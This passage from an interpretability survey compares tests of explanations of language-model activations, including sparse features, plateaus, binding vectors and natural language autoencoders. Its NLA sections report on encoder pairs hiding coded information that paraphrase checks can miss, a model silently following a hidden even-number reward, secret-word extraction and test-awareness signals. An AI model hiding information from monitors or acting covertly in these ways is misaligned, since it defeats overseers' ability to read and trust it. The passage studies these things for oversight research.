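- **Structured features**, which also copy some of the geometry. The recipe replaces the strongest feature with one that is active about as often and has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.42, the average between two real activations. It then chooses the other features so that each one's angle to the new strongest feature matches the angle in the original.

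They also repeated the trials with 100 steps that always ended exactly at the target, so that the distance to the target no longer mattered.

| Target | Mean step of the jump (fixed length) | Mean share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 51.7% |
| Structured features | 43.5 | 55.7% |
| Sparsity-matched features | 49.6 | 57.1% |
| Random features | 51.3 | 55.3% |
| Random point | 52.5 | 64.9% |

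In the first column, the structured targets come closest to real activations, and Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that relationships between features matter. The second column weakens this conclusion, because random features do about as well as structured ones once distance is accounted for. Sparsity-matched targets tend to be further from the base, which delays the jump when steps have a fixed length. All three kinds of feature combination still come much closer to real activations than random points do.

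Moving towards a target also removes the base activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this removal has a large effect of its own. When they used directions without the removal, real activations had hardly more influence than artificial ones with matching statistics. Giglemiani and colleagues' directions all include the removal, so their comparison probably has the same weakness.

### Activation plateaus

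Trials that start at a built activation give better evidence against the bag of features. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had reported that real activations sit on plateaus. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from a random point instead, the output began to change immediately.

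Giglemiani and colleagues started from each kind of activation, moved towards a random point, and recorded when the final layer's activation had moved by 20. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Structured activations, which came from the most careful recipe, were about as sensitive as random points made without any features. Sparsity-matched activations were even more sensitive.

Reconstruction error doesn't explain this. SAE reconstructions of real activations also had plateaus, and as targets they produced a jump at step 41.5 on average, compared with 41.1 for the originals. A list of features can therefore produce a normal activation if the list comes from a real one, but problems appear when the researcher chooses the features freely.

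Real activations have a lot of structure that is lost when features are chosen freely. On average, about 21 features were active, and the strongest accounted for about 49% of the total strength, compared with 10% for the next. Active features also tended to point in somewhat similar directions. The structured recipe matched these similarities only loosely, and none of the recipes reflected which features normally occur together. The results count against describing activations as an unstructured bag of features, but not against describing them as a list of features combined with rules about which lists can occur.

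Heimersheim and Mendel explain plateaus as error correction. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. The network then needs some way to ignore small values. Suppose later layers read each feature's strength $z$ as $\max(0, z - 0.2)$. A disturbance that adds 0.1 to each of 50 inactive features has no effect, because every reading stays at 0. But if an unusual combination of active features has already raised those 50 values to 0.15, the same disturbance brings them to 0.25. Each reading becomes 0.05, and the readings add up to 2.5.

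This can make a correct description fail. Suppose a model's answer about the Colosseum depends only on "Roman landmark" and "sentence about a location", and a researcher builds an activation from only those two features. The activation lacks the features that normally accompany them, so it may not be on a plateau, in which case small errors in its directions and strengths can change the answer. The researcher would conclude that the list is incomplete, although it includes everything the answer depends on.

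### Plateaus in newer models

GPT-2 Small is old and tiny, but larger models also have plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found them in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters or so, and used them to test whether feature directions are special. They rotated activations towards one candidate feature, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and measured how far each rotation had to go to leave the plateau. If $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of the two features at that point, each divided by the amount needed when that feature acts alone, the results fit

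$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$, only the size of the change matters, not its direction. With a higher $p$, a mixture of features needs a larger change than a pure feature to have the same effect. They found $p \approx 2.3$ for directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". SAE directions, which they tested in one model, gave smaller values that were still above 2. Random directions gave about 2.

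The effect is modest. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two equally influential features has to go about 5% further than either feature alone. Still, the effect is evidence that doesn't depend on how well an SAE reconstructs activations.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) shows that later layers process artificial activations differently from natural ones, even when both have the same mean and covariance. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, natural activations usually grew longer as they passed through the layers, while artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer in each model, the change in length alone separated the two kinds with a score of 0.965 to 0.997 (0.5 is chance).

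After several more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues think this suggests that the model moves these activations towards natural regions. If so, an unnatural activation may be harmless because later layers repair it. Success in the constructed-activation test would also be harder to interpret, since later layers may have corrected a flaw that came from the description. These artificial activations were drawn at random, not built by summing features, so it isn't clear how much later layers would repair a vector built from a feature list.

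### When the effects of features don't add up

Under the hypothesis, the activation is a sum of features, but the features' effects on the output may not add up in the same way, because the later layers are not linear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how far the effects depart from a sum in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest SAE features, removed random subsets of them, and recorded the effect on a behaviour. They then fitted a model in which each feature has a fixed effect, and calculated the share of the variation that the model couldn't explain.

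Suppose the behaviour's score is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. Adding the separate effects would predict 2 for the pair. The variance of the four scores is 1.1875, and the best additive model leaves 0.0625 of it unexplained, or about 5%.

The unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but it was often small. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 2%. It rose to 12% when Ma and colleagues divided the same part of the activation along randomly rotated directions. SAE features therefore seem better units than arbitrary directions. The loss recovery score could not have shown this difference.

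Interactions mattered more when they combined features to steer models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The additive model's ranking of the combinations had a correlation of 0.59 with the true ranking, and including pairs of features raised this to 0.78. In these cases, knowing what each feature does separately isn't enough to predict what the whole list will do. (Ma and colleagues left the rest of each activation in place, including the SAE's error, so they did not test whether the features were sufficient.)

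### Writing the list from the prompt

On a narrow task, a researcher can skip the encoder and write the list directly from the prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the Mary-and-John task (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name that is the right answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The constructed activation is

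$$\hat{h} = \bar{h} + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over all prompts. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average over prompts with that answer, minus $\bar{h}$. For example, suppose one number in the activation averages 2.0 overall, 2.6 when the answer is Mary, 1.7 when the repeated name is John and 2.4 when Mary comes first. The rebuilt value is then $2.0 + 0.6 - 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.7$.

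They call this a supervised dictionary. Its vectors come from recorded activations, as the helix coefficients did, but the list for a particular prompt comes only from the three labels. The dictionary is also far smaller than a lookup table with an entry for each of the roughly 100,000 possible combinations of the three attributes, because it has only one vector for each name in each role and one for each order.

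Makelov and colleagues tested the dictionary at groups of attention heads that earlier work had identified as the main stages of the task.

The sufficiency test replaced the real activations with $\hat{h}$ and divided the resulting logit difference by the normal one, which averages about 3.3. The supervised dictionaries preserved most of the logit difference.

**Necessity.** They removed what the dictionary describes and kept the remainder, by inserting $\bar{h} + (h - \hat{h})$. If the remainder contains nothing useful for the task, this should do as much damage as mean ablation. Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 normally, 0.3 after mean ablation and 0.6 with the remainder kept. The score is then $1 - (0.6 - 0.3)/(3.3 - 0.3) = 0.9$. The dictionaries also did well on this test, so the three attributes cover most of the information at these heads that is useful for the task.

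**Editing.** To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Anna. They then checked whether the model predicted the same token as it did with the real activation from the corresponding Anna prompt. The predictions matched more than 80% of the time for every attribute and group of heads. This is weaker evidence for the repeated name, because those predictions often matched without any edit.

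The sufficiency test comes closest to building an activation from scratch, because the editing test keeps the rest of the real activation. Both tests depend on choosing the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues relied on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out, and the alternatives they tried did no better. For most behaviours, nobody has worked out such a circuit.

### Comparing SAEs with a supervised dictionary

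Makelov and colleagues built the dictionaries mainly as a benchmark for SAEs. SAEs trained on IOI prompts gave clearly worse reconstructions than the supervised dictionaries, and SAEs trained on general web text were worse still. Editing with SAEs also required changing more features and had a smaller effect. With SAEs trained on web text, an edit often required changing 32 or more features, while an edit with the supervised dictionaries removed one feature and added one.

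The editing test also separated learned features from random ones better than reconstruction scores usually do. SAEs trained on IOI prompts with their feature directions frozen at random values were much worse at editing than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts. The SAEs trained on web text did only about as well as the frozen ones.

In the conference version of the same paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found that two later types of SAE could edit the attributes about as well as the supervised dictionary by changing only two features. One of these, the top-k SAE, keeps a fixed number of features per activation, which they set to three to match the number of attributes. They trained both types on IOI prompts, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose SAE would find the same features.

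An SAE's list can also be a poor guide to what the model uses. At one of the heads that copy the right name, the activation holds both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs found clear features for the right answer but few for the repeated name, whose vectors are slightly shorter. When the researchers weakened the answer's vectors, more features for the repeated name appeared. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs often split it into ten or more features with no clear meaning.

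### Binding vectors

A plain list of concepts also leaves out which ones belong together. For example, a prompt might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The list "Alice, Bob, France, Thailand" would be the same if they swapped homes.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models solve this by adding a tag to each item. The activation for a country $a$ in pair $k$ is

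$$h = f(a) + b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ is a binding vector shared by every country that appears in that position. The names have their own set of binding vectors. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

They couldn't measure $b(0)$ and $b(1)$ separately, but they could estimate the difference. They averaged the activations for the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average for the first. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves $\Delta = b(1) - b(0)$. Adding $\Delta$ to the activation for France gives

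$$f(\text{France}) + b(0) + \Delta = f(\text{France}) + b(1)$$

France now has the second pair's tag. Thailand gets the first pair's tag when the corresponding difference is subtracted from it, so the model's answer should be that Bob lives in Paris. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA still gave the original answer, with accuracies corrected for the model's general preference for some answers.

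| Binding vectors switched | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing because the two switches cancelled out and the original answers came back, as the formula predicts. If the edits had simply damaged the activations, making both should have been worse than making one. Adding random vectors in place of $\Delta$ left the accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

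Feng and Steinhardt also claim that the content and the binding vector are the only information in these activations that affects the answer. If so, the formula would be a sufficient description of the activations. The switching experiment doesn't test this claim, because it leaves the rest of each activation in place. They support the claim by copying whole activations between prompts. When they replaced the activation for one country, the model attached the new country to the same person. The formula predicts this result, but it would also happen if the activation held something else that the formula omits.

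They found binding vectors in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and vectors from one task worked in others. But they also found a question-answering task in which the model uses a different method.

Later work suggests that the formula is incomplete even for tasks like this one. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that a tag based on a group's position becomes less reliable as a prompt contains more groups of related items. It proposes that models also use a lexical mechanism, which finds the group containing the word in the question, and a reflexive mechanism, in which an item carries a pointer to itself. Copying that pointer into a prompt that doesn't contain the item should fail, because the pointer would have no target.

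## Building activations from written explanations

A sentence can express what a list of features leaves out, such as which person lives in which country. But a network's later layers need a vector, so researchers have to convert a written explanation into one before they can test it. They have mostly used another language model for this, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the text rather than from that model.

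### Simulated neurons

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 passages with the neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short explanation, for example that the neuron responds to references to films. They then gave it the explanation and other passages without the activations, and it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

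A high score doesn't show that the explanation is right about what the neuron does. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the score can't distinguish a correct explanation from one that only describes something correlated with what the neuron does.

They also ran a more expensive check, in which they inserted the simulated values into the network in place of the neuron's real ones:

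$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

$D_{\text{simulated}}$ is how much the model's output probabilities change when the neuron is set to its simulated values, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is how much they change when it is set to its average. If these are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. This constructed-activation test replaces the values of a single neuron and leaves every other neuron at its real value.

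Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations in two other ways. They checked whether each neuron responded to the texts its explanation described and only to those, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept the explanation named. Even the highest-scoring explanations were often wrong about when a neuron responds, and the interventions had little or no effect.

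### Building an input from the explanation

A researcher can also build an input from the explanation and see whether the neuron responds. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for image classifiers in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They collect the images that activate a neuron most, use a vision-language model to propose concepts those images share, and have an image generator draw new pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that strongly activate the neuron. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, so they rejected the second concept.

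In a standard classifier, their concepts had an average rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Some of this advantage may come from using the generated pictures to discard concepts that did badly.

The test shows what triggers a neuron, but not what the neuron contributes to the output. In the small four-number network, for example, the explanation that the third coordinate carries the sign would pass, although the network never reads that coordinate. The test can also pass an explanation that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to every dog, the explanation that it responds to curly-coated dogs would pass, because pictures of those dogs trigger it too.

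### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) explain a whole activation in words and rebuild it from them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models that both start as copies of the model they want to explain:

- The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, and the researchers put the activation where that token's own vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
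- The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the text, and a fitted linear map converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

Write $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for the text. Training minimises the average squared distance between the real activation and the reconstruction:

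$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The researchers rescale every activation to length 1 first, so the loss doesn't depend on the original length. They report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

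A fresh copy of the model has never received an activation from a later layer as input, so it responds to one with nonsense. For a warm-up, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the guess. After this warm-up, the FVE was typically 0.3–0.4.

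The main training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of activations recorded on ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write explanations of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation into a vector, and measure its distance from the real activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce that distance.
5. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that it becomes more likely to write explanations with a small distance. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the warm-up.

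The final NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.6–0.8. The loss does not reward explanations for being true or readable.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

To find out whether the explanations have any connection to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already contained that word several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor and added the difference to the real activation, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

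$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}) \qquad\qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

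This is steering, because the real activation stays in place. It can still work when the reconstruction is poor. If the reconstructor makes the same error $e$ on both texts, it produces $h + e$ for the original and $h + d + e$ for the edited version, and subtracting the first from the second leaves only the intended change $d$. Inserting the whole edited reconstruction would also insert the error.

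In an appendix, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report this stricter test, in which they replaced the activation at the line break with the edited reconstruction, scaled to the original length. The rhyme didn't change on Opus 4.6, but Haiku 3.5 consistently wrote "mouse" with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

The Haiku result is a success for the constructed-activation test, since only the vector's length came directly from the recorded activation. The failure on Opus is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not be good enough. Copying in a real activation from a poem that the model plans to end with "mouse" would separate the last possibility from the other two. If that also failed, replacing the activation at the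 line break in that layer would not be enough to change the plan, and the failure on Opus would not be evidence for or against the written explanation.

Putting the word "mouse" into an explanation might also make the model more likely to write "mouse" whatever it was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. (They warn that the behaviour is brittle and that they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

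Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues for a weaker reading, that the difference vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as if it had been told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The vector affects the choice, but the steering would work whether the vector represented a belief, the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

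### How much the reconstructor supplies

The reconstructor has most of the original model's knowledge, so the text only has to put the reconstructor into a similar state, not describe the activation. Slava Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* makes this point about a very similar method, which Chalnev developed independently at about the same time. In the extreme case, the verbalizer could write out the original prompt, and the reconstructor would reproduce the activation by processing it. Anthropic's NLAs sometimes quote the prompt, but they can't copy all of it, because the explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the prompts in training are longer.

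Chalnev's version describes activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B in up to 128 tokens. In a pool of 1,000 activations, the one reconstructed from the description was closest to the original 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. For example, when the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

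The verbalizer can also add conclusions of its own. If it can guess from the activation that the prompt is a maths problem, it may solve the problem while writing the explanation, and a reader then can't tell whether the answer was in the activation.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) refers to a test where a language model wrote explanations from the prompt alone, without seeing the activation. The best of ten explanations reconstructed the activation about as well as the verbalizer's did. In one way, this demonstrates sufficiency more strongly, because nothing in the text came from the activation. But it also means a good reconstruction isn't evidence that the verbalizer has found anything beyond what is in the prompt.

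The explanations can still be useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question, it did better with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the information, and the explanations let Qwen3-8B report what it otherwise couldn't.

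In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a model trained to keep a word secret and the model it came from. The resulting text revealed the word for most of the models they tried.

### Information that a reader can't see

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code in which the text looks like an ordinary description but its word order or punctuation carries the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening the explanation to two or three sentences reduced FVE a lot, but it also removed information that any reader could see.

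*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reached the same conclusion for a released NLA. When an unrelated model rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction moved by only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation.

Paraphrasing can't detect every code, though. Suppose the verbalizer learns to write "James" whenever the passage is a legal document. A good paraphrase keeps the name, so the reconstruction stays accurate, but a human reader would conclude only, and wrongly, that the passage involves someone called James.

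Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes like this in small artificial settings where every fact about the input was known. All five standard training runs produced false statements that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto exposed them by switching to a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. With the original reconstructor, changing one of the coded statements made the reconstruction noticeably worse in 53–89% of cases. With the new one, this fell to 8–23%, while true statements kept their influence. If the new reconstructor were simply weaker, the true statements should have lost influence too. The result shows that the training method can produce such codes, but not that Anthropic's NLAs contain them.

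### False details

Many claims in NLA explanations are false, even claims about the prompt. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. For example, one explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a source the passage didn't mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training while the reconstructions improved.

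Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to see which ones the reconstructor used. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the prompt damaged it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy, and they could also arise if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the prompt's subject, whether or not the claim is true. The researchers tested only claims about the prompt, which they could check, but the claims that matter most for safety are about what the model is thinking.

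*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), by researchers in the MATS training programme, describes a stronger test. The researchers asked Claude to write false descriptions for the warm-up, then trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B as usual.

| Warm-up descriptions | FVE after warm-up | Final FVE | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

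The second NLA reconstructs activations almost as well as the first, although nearly everything it writes is false. Even the ordinary NLA's explanations became less truthful during the main training, falling from 21% to 7.6%. The second NLA may do well partly because Claude's false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm-up used only the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the reconstruction may depend on a small part of the explanation. The model and its training set were small, and its NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6.

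Training did remove one kind of falsehood. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-up description, the verbalizer stopped writing the sentence within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same in every description takes up space without helping to identify the activation.

Researchers disagree about whether the false details affect the reconstruction. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2% had a clear effect. This is a lower bound, because the test missed most cases of a topic that was known to be in the activation. By contrast, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that in Qwen 3.6-27B, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations lowered FVE by 0.219, while replacing the general themes lowered it by only 0.072, even though about 90% of the specific claims were false.

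The two results are compatible. If five names all indicate the same subject, changing one does little, just as ablating one of several redundant components can have no effect, but changing all five removes the subject. Changing a name can also change the topic. Replacing Bing Maps with Stripe turns a passage about mapping into one about payments, so the swap doesn't cleanly separate details from the general topic.

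Denamganaï tested directly whether reconstruction can distinguish true explanations from false ones. An activation's own explanation gave a closer reconstruction than explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it gave a closer reconstruction than the same explanation with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï also treated the verbalizer's explanations as true, though some probably already contained errors.

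Researchers can't check claims about the model's thoughts against the prompt, so they need other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gathered such evidence for claims that the model suspects it is being tested. These claims were more common on test prompts than in real use. They became more common when the researchers steered the model towards that suspicion, and usually less common when Claude rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. These results support the claims much better than a high FVE does. They still don't establish that the model has the suspicion, because an activation that only represented how artificial the prompt looks could change in the same way.

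### Variance explained and behaviour

As with other reconstructions, a high FVE doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. In the small four-number network, the activations are $(s, sm, s, 0)$ and the output is $y = h_1 + h_2 + 4h_4$. Consider two reconstructions, each with one coordinate missing:

| Reconstruction | FVE | Mean of $s \cdot y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(s, sm, 0, 0)$ | 78% | 2.5 |
| $(0, sm, s, 0)$ | 78% | 1.5 |

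Both have an average squared error of 1, out of a total variance of 4.5. The first leaves the output unchanged because the network doesn't use the third coordinate, while the second lowers the score for the right answer by 40%.

Activations from unrelated texts differ a lot, so an NLA can get a good FVE by identifying the topic and the last few words. But the model's next output may depend on a much smaller difference. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B sums such as "4 * 7 =" and described the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, a linear probe recovered the first digit every time, but none of 50 descriptions contained the whole answer. A vector built from such a description may well lack the answer, unless the reconstructor recomputed it.

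Further training doesn't necessarily fix this. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 steps and found that every measure of usefulness improved over the first 100. After that, the explanations became less informative about a book's period and about how the model was solving a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept getting better. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may crowd out the ones an auditor wants.

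### Rewarding true claims

If reconstruction doesn't favour true explanations, researchers can reward truth separately. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a reward for names and numbers in the explanations that also appear in the prompt. Over 800 steps, the share that matched rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. Explanations could therefore become truer without making reconstruction worse, but the original training didn't reward this. However, exact matching also rewards copying from the prompt, which doesn't show how the model uses the copied details.

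Bazzani and Mossing had a language model judge the claims instead, and used the extra reward only for the last 50 steps. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear loss was lower sensitivity to concepts the researchers had injected. When they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is less likely to be false.

Their improved NLA also reads activations from 28 layers and from earlier tokens, but still reconstructs only one layer at one token. This helps with auditing but makes the explanation a worse test case for sufficiency, because the text can now include information that wasn't in the activation it is supposed to describe. We can't tell from the reconstruction score which parts of the text those are.

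## How the tests compare as evidence

Most explanations of a real activation leave something out, and nobody can say exactly what, but we can in the small four-number network. For example, the explanation that its hidden layer stores only the sign $s$ is partly right, but the layer also stores the strength $m$, which determines whether the output is $2s$ or $3s$.

### An incomplete explanation under all four tests

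The network computes $h = (s, sm, s, 0)$ and $y = h_1 + h_2 + 4h_4$, and the mean of $s \cdot y$ is 2.5.

Zeroing the first coordinate leaves $y = sm$ and lowers the mean of $s \cdot y$ to 1.5, which is 60% of normal. Zeroing the second leaves $y = s$ and lowers the mean to 40% of normal. Both coordinates matter by this measure, but $y$ has the right sign on all four inputs in both cases, so a researcher who measured accuracy would call neither coordinate necessary. If the second coordinate is resampled instead, $s \cdot y$ is 2, 3, 0 or −1 with equal probability. Its mean is again 40% of normal, but the sign is right only half the time, so the same researcher would now call the second coordinate necessary. These results show only that the output depends on a coordinate, not whether it depends on the sign or the strength stored there.

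Activation patching succeeds exactly, because copying the whole hidden vector transfers the strength, which the explanation omits, along with the sign. A patch between two inputs with the same sign but different strengths would expose the omission. For example, copying from $(s=+1, m=2)$ into $(s=+1, m=1)$ changes $y$ from 2 to 3, although the explanation predicts no change. But a researcher who thinks only the sign matters has little reason to try this pair.

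Causal scrubbing makes such swaps systematically. Inputs with the same sign are equivalent under the explanation, so each activation gets the strength $m'$ of a random input with that sign, and $y = s(1+m')$. To construct an activation from scratch, the researcher must choose the second coordinate without knowing the strength. Using the average strength, 1.5, gives $(s, 1.5s, s, 0)$ and $y = 2.5s$.

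| | Normal | Scrubbed | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s \cdot y$ when $m=1$ | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 |
| $s \cdot y$ when $m=2$ | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 |
| Mean of $s \cdot y$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean error per input | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error per input | | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both tests preserve the mean exactly and have an average error of 0.5 on individual inputs. The squared error is twice as large under scrubbing, because scrubbing compares the input's strength with another random strength, while construction compares it with the average. Scores from the two tests therefore aren't directly comparable, even for the same explanation.

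If we add the strength to the explanation, both errors fall to zero, but the result for the constructed activation is more informative. No two of the four inputs are now equivalent, so scrubbing can only replace each activation with itself, and the explanation would pass no matter how the network stored the strength. To construct an activation, the researcher has to write down how the layer stores the strength. The right formula, $(s, sm, s, 0)$, has no error. The formula $(s, m, s, 0)$ contains the same two facts but gives $y = s + m$, which for negative inputs is 0 or 1 instead of −2 or −3.

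### What averages hide

The mean stays at 2.5 because the gains on weak inputs exactly cancel the losses on strong ones. Several standard scores can hide errors in the same way. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as average performance with only the proposed components active, divided by average normal performance. By that ratio, the sign-only activation gets a perfect score of 2.5/2.5. Their framework also includes a measure that compares predicted and actual effects on each input before averaging.

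*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for models that are designed to be interpretable. An explanation has to predict how much an intervention will change the output, and the prediction has to be within a fixed tolerance $\xi$ of the observed change:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

For the sign-only activation, the predicted change is 0 and the actual change is always 0.5. The explanation therefore fails on every input with a tolerance of 0.4 and passes on every input with 0.5, so the researcher should set the tolerance before seeing the results.

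Even an average of per-input errors can hide an important omission. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs. Suppose the strength is 2 on 1% of inputs and 1 on the rest, so its average is 1.01. The sign-only activation is then off by 0.01 on ordinary inputs and by 0.99 on the rare ones. The average error is only about 0.02, so the strength looks unimportant unless someone checks the largest errors.

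### What each result supports

In the table below, a test succeeds when it gives the result the explanation predicts. Ablation should break the behaviour, activation patching should change the output to match the source, and the other two tests should produce an output that matches the one from the real activation.

| Test | What it keeps of the real activation | What success supports | What failure supports | Typical false pass | Typical false failure |
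|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Everything except the removed part | The behaviour needs something in that part | The behaviour can survive this removal | The replacement value causes the damage | Later layers make up for the loss |
| Activation patching | The whole source activation, or the chosen directions of it | This location can transfer the difference between the two inputs | This location alone can't transfer it in this base run | The patch copies something unexplained, or a subspace patch uses a dormant route | The behaviour also needs another part that the patch left unchanged |
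| Causal scrubbing | Only what equivalent inputs have in common | Information outside the explanation doesn't change the average result | The network uses something that the explanation leaves out | Errors cancel, or no inputs are equivalent and nothing moves | Swaps create combinations that no ordinary input produces |
| Constructed activation | Nothing recorded on the input | The description and the method of building a vector from it are together enough | The description or the method of building the vector is inadequate | The vector uses a dormant route, or the method supplies missing information | A correct description becomes a poor or unnatural vector |

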